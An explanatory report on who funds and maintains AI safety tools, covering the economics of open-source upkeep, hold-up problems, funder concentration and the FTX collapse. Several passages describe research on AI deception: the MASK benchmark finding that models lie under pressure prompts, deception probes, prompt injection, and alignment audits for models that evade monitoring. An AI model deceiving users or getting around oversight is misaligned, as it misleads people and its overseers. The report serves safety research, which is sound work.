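# Who Keeps AI Safety Tools Running: Funding, Maintenance and Succession

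## What AI safety tools consist of

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it is experimental, and the experiments use software and data that many groups share. An evaluation framework is software that runs tests on AI models and records the results. Interpretability tooling lets a researcher read and change the computations inside a model. A red-teaming dataset is a collection of prompts or tasks for testing whether someone can get a model to behave harmfully. The name comes from exercises in which one team plays the attacker.

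Most of these tools are free to use, but all of them need continuing work. This report covers who maintains them, what happens to a tool when the organisation behind it closes or moves on, and whether the arrangements that have kept some shared scientific databases and programs running for decades would also make safety tools last. The answers depend partly on what the tools consist of, because a program, a website and a list of prompts decay in different ways.

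A single small project can need all three kinds of tool. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a language model deceives people, what inside the model is responsible, and whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### Testing for deception: the evaluation framework

A model that gives a false answer may be lying or may have the facts wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to distinguish the two. Each item starts from a proposition with a known answer, for example that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The researcher sends the model a "pressure prompt", which sets up a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as writing a press release for a client with something to hide. The researcher also asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the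 proposition is yes-or-no. A second language model, the judge, converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and ordinary code compares the values.

The test counts a lie when a model's statement under pressure differs from its belief, and an inaccuracy when its belief differs from the true value. "Belief" means only an answer the model gives consistently when it is not under pressure. Evasive replies and inconsistent beliefs go into a separate category. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the computing power used for training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), so a test of factual knowledge cannot stand in for this one. On 150 items that the team labelled by hand, the automatic judge agreed with the human label 86.4 per cent of the time, so roughly one in seven of its verdicts was wrong or at least disputed.

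The public part of MASK has 1,000 items. An evaluation framework sends each one to several models and retries when a connection drops. The documentation for *Inspect*, a framework created by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test as a "task" with three parts. The dataset holds the prompts and target answers. The solver gets a response from the model, either with a single call or by letting the model work through many steps with tools. The scorer grades the response. For MASK, the dataset would hold the propositions and prompts, the solver would send them, and the scorer would call the judge and do the comparison.

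An evaluation framework takes in a task and a model and produces scores and a log. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from NAAIMES, a network through which nine countries and the European Union coordinate their work on AI measurement. It advises evaluators to keep every input and output, along with the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. Two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and without these records nobody can later tell a change in the model from a change in the set-up. The guide also gives two reasons to share a framework: evaluators who write their own make their own mistakes, and their results are harder for other people to repeat.

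### Looking inside: interpretability tooling

An evaluation can show that a model often lies under pressure, but its log contains what the model wrote, not the computation behind it. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. An interpretability library such as TransformerLens loads a model, saves its activations and lets the researcher edit, remove or replace them while the model runs to see how its output changes. This requires an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

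A common next step is to train a probe, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) defines as a classifier on internal activations that labels examples as honest or deceptive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) feed the model the same statement of fact twice, as though the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record the activations at one layer and discard those for the last five tokens (word fragments), which might reveal whether the statement is true. They then train a logistic regression to predict, from the remaining activations alone, which instruction came before the statement. The hope is that the probe learns to detect an intention to deceive in other settings too.

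With the usual wording of the two instructions, the standard probe scored an AUC of 0.374 on MASK's "known facts" items. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork. A probe with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697, but Natarajan and colleagues picked it after seeing how all the probes did on those items, so that figure is closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect. Among 2,000 probes with different settings, the wording of the instructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in performance. The software is therefore not much use as a detector to someone who inherits it without the exact prompts.

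Even a good probe would not identify what causes a deceptive answer. It shows that a model's activations differ between honest and deceptive answers, but that difference can be a by-product. To test for a cause, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes, which is why libraries let users edit activations as well as read them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* treats it as an open question whether a model has a consistent internal mechanism that operates every time it deceives.

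The largest open-weight models do not fit on a researcher's own computer. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) describes a library and a service that address this problem. Researchers write an experiment with the NNsight library, then run it on a local machine or send it to NDIF, which runs it on shared graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes another service that users can run without a GPU, a public database of data from inside models with free tools that work in a web browser.

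### Checking refusals: the red-teaming dataset

For the last part of the project, the researcher needs harmful requests and a way to decide what counts as a bad answer. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe requests. Without the safe ones, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses such a set, sending each prompt to the model eight times and using a separate grading model, WildGuard, to label each response for refusal and for harm. The two labels can differ. A response that does not refuse may still give no help, and the harm label also covers responses that only begin to comply or just repeat the request.

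Most of the labour in a careful dataset goes into rules about what a response may and may not contain. AILuminate is a safety test from MLCommons, an industry and academic nonprofit that also runs the standard speed tests for AI hardware. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve categories of hazard and gives such rules for each. A response may describe violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. For example, a character in a story may urge an accomplice to rob a bank, but the chatbot may not urge the user to. Three suppliers wrote most of the 24,000 prompts from the standpoint of two imaginary users, one who asks for the harmful thing outright and one who knows enough to add a misleading excuse. Several language models then judge the responses together, human raters check a small share of them, and the system under test receives a grade from Poor to Excellent.

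Researchers reuse these collections heavily. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) draws its main dataset from five public sets:

| Source | Prompts taken |
|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 |
| OR-Bench (hard subset) | 500 |
| SorryBench | 440 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 |
| HarmBench | 200 |

That makes 1,973 prompts, or 1,946 after removing duplicates. The overlap is small, but a faulty prompt in one collection may also be in another, and a correction to the original will not reach the copies unless somebody applies it there too.

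### Four things that need upkeep

Most AI safety tools combine parts that age differently, so it is hard to say how long each kind of tool lasts. Code, hosted services, data and their maintainers' knowledge each need a different kind of work.

Code can stop working even if nobody changes it. Nearly every program relies on outside software, called its dependencies, which other people change for their own reasons. The UK AI Security Institute's release notes for Inspect describe a typical case, in which responses streamed through one component failed with newer versions of OpenAI's Python package. A user who had updated that package could find that a test no longer worked, even though it had run the week before. The fix is usually small, but someone has to notice the fault, understand it and publish a new release.

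A hosted service is a tool that someone must run on servers. It stops when the bills go unpaid, whereas an old copy of a library will often still run on an old computer. Hosting costs depend on the scale of the service. Neuronpedia, for example, offers more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related records, and a search over 50 million entries. Some of this requires running a model on demand.

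Datasets become less useful over time, even though a file of prompts needs no repairs and costs almost nothing to store. Once test questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and scores then rise because the models have already seen the questions. Models may also improve until all the good ones score about the same, which evaluators call saturation. Keeping a dataset useful means writing new items and holding some back, as Ren and colleagues did with 500 items they never published.

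Maintainers' knowledge is the hardest part to see from outside. It includes why a team dropped an item, which strange results are known faults, and where the passwords are. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, which announced a guide to the systems around Inspect, describes much of this work as "invisible, rarely documented" and built from scratch by every team that attempts serious evaluation.

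AILuminate contains all four, but an outsider may be able to save only part of it. The program that runs the test and a tenth of the 12,000 practice prompts are public, and MLCommons supplies the other practice prompts on request. It keeps the 12,000 official prompts confidential so that developers cannot tune their systems to them. It also withholds the exact make-up of the judging models, because a developer could otherwise use those models as a filter to earn a perfect grade. Both decisions are sensible, but they mean that if MLCommons disappeared without handing anything over, others could run a similar test but could not reproduce the official grades.

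### Open source, maintainers and public goods

Most of the code in this field is open source, meaning its owners publish it under a licence that lets anyone use, copy, change and redistribute it. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), a release of Inspect, carries the MIT licence, which requires little more than that copies keep the copyright notice, and which disclaims any warranty. Datasets often carry a Creative Commons licence instead; the public AILuminate prompts, for example, are free to reuse with credit. Such licences let anyone make a fork, a copy that others develop separately. Decode, the project behind Neuronpedia, offers both code and data on these terms and hopes that researchers who fork them will contribute their improvements back. Others can therefore keep using and developing the code if its owner disappears, but the licence doesn't oblige anyone to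 fix it or pay for servers.

Maintainers review changes, repair faults and publish releases. A tool may have very few of them; TransformerLens lists two. Maintainers also decide whose changes to accept. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, publishes *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, and accepts code only from contributors it has approved beforehand. Others can report faults and upload the logs that demonstrate them.

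Open-source code is what economists call a public good, something that many people can use at once and from which nobody can, or does, exclude those who do not pay. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave up its own evaluation framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and told the UK AI Security Institute that some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. The licence allowed Apollo to use those features for free, and its use took nothing away from other users. This is a good reason to share code, but it also makes the code hard to fund, because each user can wait for another to pay.

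The other parts of a tool fit the definition less well. The operator of a hosted service can require a password or a fee, and one user's long job on a shared GPU delays the next user's. A secret set of prompts excludes people by design, and wide exposure can spoil it. Maintainers' time is also limited, so hours spent on one user's problem are unavailable to others. An operator could in principle charge for any of these if enough people wanted them. Demand varies a good deal between kinds of tool, as does whether any of it comes from outside alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend).

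## Which safety tools are useful outside alignment research

Some alignment research tools have many uses outside the field, while others have almost none. Tools in the second group depend on whoever pays for alignment research, and losing that money would usually mean losing the tool. Economists have studied the same problem in factories and printing works, and two of their ideas help to tell the two groups apart.

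### Specialised assets and the hold-up problem

Asset specificity is how much value an asset loses when its owner moves it to its next best use. A van has low specificity because almost any business could use one, while a mould for one car maker's door handle has high specificity. The economist Oliver Williamson made the idea central to his work on why firms make some things and buy others. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), applies it to locations, brands and people's skills as well as machines. Some specificity appears only after work begins, because some of what people learn on a job is useful only in that job.

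A customer may have many bidders to choose from before signing a contract, but once the two sides have made investments specific to each other, both have few alternatives. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, describe how either side can then press the other for better terms, which economists call the hold-up problem. In their example, the owner of a printing press leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500, and the remaining $4,000 just repays the cost of buying it. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and offer little more than $3,500, because the owner has no better offer. The owner can also pressure the publisher, for instance by alleging breakdowns when a newspaper has to go to print.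 Klein and colleagues suggest this is one reason newspapers generally own their presses. Book publishers generally do not, since they can wait longer and use a press anywhere in the country.

The amount exposed to this pressure is the asset's value in its present use minus its value in its next best use. For the press, that is $5,500 minus $3,500, or $2,000 a day.

The same subtraction works for a safety tool, as this example with invented numbers shows. A small team spends $900,000 building a set of deception tests for one AI company, and upkeep costs $200,000 a year. The company agrees to pay $500,000 a year, which would let the team break even over three years as it hopes to. A bank would pay $260,000 a year to run the same tests on its customer-service chatbot. The difference between the two payments, $240,000 a year, is the value at risk. Once the tests exist, the AI company can cut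 its offer to $270,000, and the team does better to accept than to switch to the bank or close. It then recovers only $210,000 of its $900,000. Without the bank, the company could cut its offer to just over $200,000, and the team would recover almost nothing.

A team that expects this may refuse to build the tests, or may build something more general that suits the AI company less well but has other buyers. Williamson notes that specificity is partly such a design choice, and that reducing it usually means some loss of performance.

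Charities or governments fund many safety tools, and such funders have little reason to impose worse terms on the people they support. Subtracting a tool's value in its next best use from its current value is still useful, because the difference also measures how much value would be lost if the funder left. A tool with no other use would lose all its value.

### Usefulness, price and replacement cost

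Users pay nothing for free software, so its usefulness, its market price and the cost of replacing it can be very different. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, is an example. In 2025 its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. He wanted $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring, and said that $30,000 would let him manage the library for the rest of the year. One commenter counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on it, some of them from Meta's research group.

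Neither figure measures how useful the library is. The request covers a developer's time, and the count gives the same weight to a repository that hundreds of people use as to one that its author abandoned after a week. Apollo Research said that some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. This is an estimate of the time needed to replace those features, and it would be just as true if Apollo were the only user.

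A tool needs money or staff time to keep running. Its maintainer could ask the organisations that find it useful for support, but many that depend on a free tool will say no.

### Evaluation frameworks and capability tests

General evaluation frameworks are clearly useful outside alignment research. One of the most widely used is the lm-evaluation-harness from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. It runs standard tests, such as sets of exam questions, on many language models with the same prompts and scoring rules. The project's documentation lists NVIDIA, Cohere and MosaicML among dozens of organisations that use it internally, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used it to run a public leaderboard. These companies would want to know how good a model is even if alignment research didn't exist. However, the harness is free, so companies can rely on it without paying EleutherAI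 anything.

Inspect has a narrower set of known users. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has built its own cloud platform on top of it and contributes code. The UK AI Security Institute says that other governments also use it, and counts more than 240 contributors. Apollo and METR both work on AI safety, so their use of it is poor evidence of outside demand. Legal compliance may be a better source of such demand. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess them, and Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) suggests that open-source frameworks could make this easier, though this isn't evidence that companies already use them this way.

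Promptfoo is the best evidence that a general framework can earn money. It began as an open-source framework for testing prompts and grew into a commercial platform for developers and security teams, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used it, that 130,000 use it each month, and that teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies rely on it. The last figure probably overstates the number of paying customers, because it also counts teams that use only the free version. Still, the company had 23 staff, which is a lot for this field.

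Capability tests, which measure how well a model performs a task, have the largest market. Mercor recruits experts to help train and test AI models. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that the company now builds custom benchmarks that measure models against a particular company's own standards. One of Mercor's chief executives argues that a model can do well on a public benchmark and still fail on the systems and policies of a specific business. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, but much of that is for training data, and the leading AI companies have been the main buyers, so only part of it is spending on tests. Still, customers do pay for tests, and most of what they want is unrelated to alignment.

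These buyers also want something different from a shared research tool. A benchmark made for one insurer's claims department is highly specific to that department, and the insurer has every reason to keep it private. Revenue from such work could support a company that also maintains a free framework, as it did at Promptfoo, but it doesn't automatically reach the maintainers of a framework the company doesn't own.

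### Red-teaming data

Businesses that offer customers a chatbot have their own reasons to test it with attacks before release: they worry about leaks of private data and about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that Promptfoo filled a gap left by older security scanners, which could not deal with prompt injection or with a model that promised a user something it had no authority to deliver. Webster and D'Angelo say that testing for such risks turned out to be the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially at large companies.

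Haize Labs sold similar services, working on red-teaming and safeguards with the leading AI companies and selling an evaluation and monitoring platform to large businesses. In September 2026 Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company, bought Haize Labs for an undisclosed sum. Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, reports that Beacon owns 45 software firms, whose 22,000 customers range from campgrounds to construction companies.

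These customers pay to have someone attack their systems. A public file of harmful requests such as AdvBench may be a useful starting point, but anyone can download it, and it becomes less informative as developers train on it. Customers therefore pay people to invent and run new attacks, and little of that money reaches whoever maintains an old public dataset, even one that hundreds of researchers cite.

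### Interpretability libraries and feature databases

Interpretability seems very specialised, because few businesses care what happens inside a model as long as it works. Most known users of TransformerLens work on AI safety or interpretability, including Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and Decode, which the Manifund commenter named. Another commenter called the library invaluable to ARENA, a course that trains people for alignment research. Neel Nanda, who created the library, paid for Meyer's first two months. The Manifund commenter also named Meta, which is outside the field, but Meta can import the package for free.

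The case is stronger in biology. The company Goodfire sells an interpretability platform, Ember, that lets users inspect and change what a model has learned. One of its earliest collaborators was the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation whose model, Evo 2, learned from DNA instead of text. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu says that the company's tools extracted new biological concepts from Evo 2. Goodfire has since used interpretability to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease. Biologists may want to look inside such a model because it has learned a pattern they have missed, and they would still have that reason if alignment research stopped.

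The $50 million that Goodfire raised in that round is only limited evidence that its tools are useful outside alignment research, because it came less than a year after the company's founding, from investors betting on future customers. One of them was Anthropic, an AI company with its own reasons to care about alignment. Investment in Ember also doesn't fund repairs to free libraries.

Goodfire's price has since risen a great deal. OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. If the report is right, the high price reflects a safety problem at an AI company. It shows that safety work can command a lot of money, but not that the work is useful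 outside alignment research.

Hosted feature databases are the least useful to outsiders. A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that researchers have linked to a concept, and Neuronpedia stores records of millions of them. Each record describes one particular model, so a company that runs a different model learns little from it. Outsiders can still use the idea of a searchable database. The Arc Institute, for example, has put a viewer for Evo 2's features online. But since Neuronpedia's data is of little use to them and its tools are free, its outside value, as measured by the subtraction, is probably close to zero.

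### Alignment audits

An alignment audit tests whether a model pursues aims that nobody gave it, for example by deceiving its users or getting around the systems that monitor it. Ordinary businesses have some interest in this. In announcing the Promptfoo purchase, OpenAI (2026) lists agents that break their owner's policies among the risks companies need to test for, along with data leaks and misuse of tools. But a business mostly wants to know whether an agent will break the business's rules. An alignment researcher also wants to know whether the model would behave well during the test and badly afterwards, and it is hard to name a company outside AI development that pays to find that out.

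The companies that train the most capable models use such audits. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside groups that would work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. This arrangement is evidence that the audits are useful, but it does not show what companies would pay for them, because a company can take part in an audit without paying for it.

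An audit group has so few possible clients that it is in much the same position as the press owner. The client also controls access to the model, so it could push for worse terms without changing the fee, for instance by narrowing the questions or delaying publication. OpenAI's arrangement has protocols for the scope of the work, disputes and publication. Those are the right subjects for such an agreement, because an auditor with no alternative client would be most likely to concede on them.

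The usual remedy for hold-up, putting the buyer and supplier under one owner, would make matters worse here. Williamson and Klein and colleagues both expect common ownership when a supplier is highly specialised, and Williamson reports that more than 800 empirical tests by 2006 broadly supported the underlying theory. A newspaper can own its press without harming the newspaper, but an audit loses its independence, and with it much of its value, if the AI company owns the auditor. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire and also chose it as an assessor, although OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

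### What an open licence changes

An open licence reduces an owner's leverage over users, because they can fork the code if the owner demands money or neglects it. It also limits the control that a buyer of the company gains. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions, and to build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents in businesses. The Next Web reports that OpenAI promised to keep Promptfoo open source under its existing licence. Webster and D'Angelo add that Promptfoo will continue to support models from many providers, which matters because OpenAI would own a tool used to test its competitors' models. OpenAI isn't obliged to put as much work into the free version as before, but it can't take back the code that people already have.

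OpenAI did not disclose the price it paid for Promptfoo. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) cites an estimate that the company was worth $119 million after its previous funding round. Since the main code was free to copy, a buyer paying anything near that much must have wanted something else, such as the customers, the commercial product or the staff.

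Humanloop's closure comes closer to showing the effect of losing staff alone. The London company ran a platform that helped businesses test and compare language models, and City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry* mentions financial services firms among Humanloop's customers. In August 2025 Anthropic hired its three founders and most of its engineers and researchers. Humanloop (2025) described this to customers as an acquisition, but Bowden (2025), in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*, explains that Anthropic did not acquire the company's assets or intellectual property. Humanloop had already stopped billing, and it gave customers until 8 September, less than four weeks, to export their data before the platform shut down. Although Humanloop had paying users outside alignment research, the platform closed because the people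 who ran it were worth more to Anthropic.

Other deals follow the same pattern. Haize Labs' team became Beacon's applied research group. In the Goodfire talks, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was particularly interested in the work of one researcher, Nick Cammarata, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

For an open-source tool, then, the specific asset may be what the maintainers know. Similarly, Klein and colleagues note in passing that buying a machine does not solve the hold-up problem if one employee has a special ability to maintain it. Many companies pay high salaries for skill in building AI systems, but knowing why a particular library handles a particular model in an odd way is worth almost nothing elsewhere. A maintainer who leaves loses only the value of that specific knowledge, and the new salary easily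 makes up for it. The tool's users lose access to both the skill and the knowledge, and they can't recover either by forking the code.

In the printing-press example, the owner of the specialised asset bears the loss and needs protecting. With free software, the users need protecting more, because the maintainer can usually stop work without much loss, while most of the value at risk belongs to people who never paid anything and have no contract.

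### Whether useful tools speed up AI development

A tool that helps companies with no interest in alignment may also help them build more capable models sooner, so a funder who pays for it to improve safety could instead make AI less safe. Some companies in this section market their products in ways that support this worry. Mercor presents its custom benchmark as the starting point for further training, which makes the customer's model more capable. Goodfire advertises that Ember can explain a model and improve its performance, and in February 2026 the company published work that uses a model's internal features as a training signal to reduce hallucinations, meaning confident false statements. Fewer hallucinations make a model safer in some ways, but also a better product.

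The companies that could do the most with these tools need them least, because firms that spend billions of dollars on training can build their own frameworks and already buy tests from suppliers like Mercor. A free tool saves them a little time, whereas a university group or small nonprofit may be unable to do a project without one. That is why Nanda, in supporting Meyer's request, stressed the value of open-source tools to people outside the big organisations.

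That reply is fairly convincing for a framework that runs tests and records the results, since large companies already have several of those. It is less convincing for a new interpretability method that turns out to improve training, because the companies may gain something they did not have. A funder would then have to judge whether the safety benefit is larger. The worry is weak when the money maintains a tool that is already public. If TransformerLens lost its maintainers, a large AI company could keep a private fork running with one or two engineers, while most of the researchers who use the library to study safety could not.

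## Who pays, and how far the field depends on one funder

The most specialised safety tools depend on money for alignment research, and much of that money comes from private donors through a small number of grantmaking organisations. In 2025 one of these organisations gave more than twice as much as all the others combined.

That organisation is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of the money it gives away comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports.

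### The largest funders in 2025 and 2026

These figures are best guesses from public information, in millions of dollars, and cover only each funder's AI safety work. A dash means no figure is public.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 226 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | – | 350 | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 89 | 30 | 8 |
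| Macroscopic | 30 | – | 100 | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 27 | 20 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | – | – | 1 |
| Manifund | 6 | 234 | 6 | 1 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | – | – | 1 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 554 | | 1,780 | 109 |

Longview mostly advises rich donors on which grants to make. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Several of the smaller funds specialise in fast or small grants. For example, Manifund can pay out within days, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000.

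Coefficient accounts for about 72 per cent of the 2025 total and about 56 per cent of the sums expected for 2026. The effective number of funders also takes account of how the others divide the rest. It is one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares, so four funders with a quarter each would give an effective number of four. Eight funders gave money in 2025, but the effective number was only about 1.8, because Coefficient's squared share (0.52) makes up nearly all of the sum (0.54). The effective number rises to about 2.6 for 2026.

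Much of that rise depends on two rough estimates. The Longview figure is double what Longview moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation figure is extrapolated from $130 million of announced grants, and the foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. If both figures were half the estimate, Coefficient's share would be 68 per cent and the effective number about 2.1.

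The 2025 figures have faults too. Coefficient's total includes only grants it has made public, so its true share may be higher. About $5 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total went to biosecurity and other causes, though removing it changes Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point. The table also counts some money twice, because some funders give to others on the list, and it leaves out governments, including the British government, which pays for Inspect.

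None of these totals is a budget for tools. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* set aside roughly $40 million over five months for technical research, and tools were at most a part of that. Other money goes to work that involves no software, such as the projects on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, for which Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million.

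Still, upkeep costs little compared with these sums. At the rate TransformerLens's maintainer asked for, a year of his work would cost $60,000, about 0.01 per cent of what the funders gave in 2025. A shortage of money in the field as a whole can't explain why a request like that goes unanswered. Its small size may be part of the reason. Coefficient's public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million and Manifund's about $26,000. If a $60,000 request takes nearly as long to check as a $2 million one, a busy grantmaker at a large foundation will tend to pick the larger one. Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which suit small requests better, together gave less than 2 per cent of the 2025 total.

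### Several grants from the same donors

A tool with grants from three organisations may be no safer than a tool with one grant if the same donors fund all three organisations.

Lightcone Commons, a fund that started in 2026, got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. Coefficient gives to BlueDot, which makes small grants of its own. A maintainer could therefore list Coefficient, BlueDot and Lightcone Commons as three funders, even though a large part of all three grants came from Moskovitz and Tuna. If they stopped giving, all three could shrink within a year or so.

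Some funders also give other people a budget and let them choose the recipients. Manifund calls these people regrantors, and each of them decides alone. A regrantor who understands a library may fund it after a foundation's staff have turned it down, but this doesn't protect the maintainer if the donor's money runs out. At Longview, many donors may follow one team's recommendation. If one donor runs out of money, the others can still give, but a tool could lose all of them if the team thinks poorly of it.

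So a maintainer who wants to know how much a project depends on one funder has to find out whose money is behind each grant and who decided to make it. The names on the grant letters are not a reliable guide to either. Astralis Foundation, for instance, runs its call in collaboration with Macroscopic, so two funders' names appear on one pot of money and one application. The effective number of 1.8 is, if anything, too high, because it treats every organisation in the table as a separate source.

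### Why a useful tool can find no payer

Users could in theory reduce this dependence by paying for the tools themselves. An example with invented numbers shows why they often don't.

Suppose an interpretability library costs $150,000 a year to maintain. Sixty research groups use it, and each would lose $5,000 worth of working time a year without it, so the library is worth $300,000 a year to its users, twice what it costs. To cover the cost, the maintainer asks each group for $2,500. A group that expects the other 59 to pay can keep its money, since $147,500 will almost certainly be enough, and a group that expects most of the others to refuse should do the same, since $2,500 won't save the library. Paying makes sense only for a group that thinks its own contribution will decide whether the library survives, and with sixty groups that is rarely true. No group will pay the whole bill alone,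 because it would be spending $150,000 to save $5,000.

Economists call this free riding, though it doesn't require anyone to be selfish. A university group may have no budget for software it can download for free.

A charitable funder can pay for a shared library when no single group will, because it counts the benefit to all sixty groups. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) make this argument for the OpenAI Foundation's grants of more than $125 million for creating and preserving scientific datasets. They write that some datasets of enormous public value may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. Their programme is for the life sciences, but the reasoning also applies to a library for studying language models.

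With two such funders, a smaller version of the problem returns. Suppose each values the library's survival at $300,000 and would pay the full $150,000 if it knew the other would not. A funder that pays gains $150,000 whatever the other does, while one that waits gains $300,000 if the other pays and nothing otherwise. When neither knows the other's plans, the only stable pattern in which both behave alike is for each to pay half the time, because paying and waiting are then worth the same on average. A quarter of the time nobody pays and the library closes, and another quarter both pay when one payment would have been enough. With five such funders, the chance that nobody pays rises to about 42 per cent.

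Real funders can talk to each other and agree that one of them will pay. But someone has to start the conversation, and a library that costs $150,000 a year is a small item for an organisation that gives away hundreds of millions.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The field has already lost one large funder suddenly. The Future Fund started in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It said it would give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, with AI safety among its main interests. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million. Some of this went through regrantors, who chose grants separately but all relied on one company's money.

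In early November 2022 FTX could not meet its customers' withdrawals. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. People who had left jobs or hired staff because of a promised grant were left without that money.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost money, but paused most new commitments in related areas while it worked out how much it could afford. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered emergency grants of less than $10,000 as bridge funding, or short-term money to cover a gap. These grants helped people who needed a month's rent more than they helped organisations with a payroll.

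Grantees who had already been paid also risked having to return the money. In a US bankruptcy, the people who wind up the company can sue to recover payments from the previous two years if the company was insolvent and got nothing of comparable value in return. A gift can easily fit that description, even if the recipient knew nothing of any fraud. A group that had spent its grant on salaries might therefore owe all of it back, and for months nobody could say how likely that was. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems, later returned $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity, agreed to return about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

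For a tool's maintainer, the clawbacks are perhaps more worrying than the loss of the funder. A maintainer can prepare for losing a funder by keeping a year's costs in the bank, but that does not work if the reserve came from the funder that failed.

FTX was also smaller, relative to the field, than Coefficient is now, and a bigger funder was there to help. If Coefficient had stopped giving in 2025, the remaining funders, who together gave $154 million that year, would have had to multiply their giving by 3.6 to replace its $400 million.

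### Whether the field needs several large funders

Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for major donors, cites FTX in a 2026 argument against relying on one dominant funder. He would rather have two Coefficient Givings of the present size than one twice as large. He judges whether a field is too concentrated by asking whether another funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the current one withdrew. He thinks many of Coefficient's grantees have no such alternative.

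Lewars compares the situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. A single programme officer's decision, made under uncertainty, can determine whether an organisation survives. Grantees know this, and Lewars says he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. The dominant funder also influences which projects other donors consider, since smaller ones usually follow its assessments.

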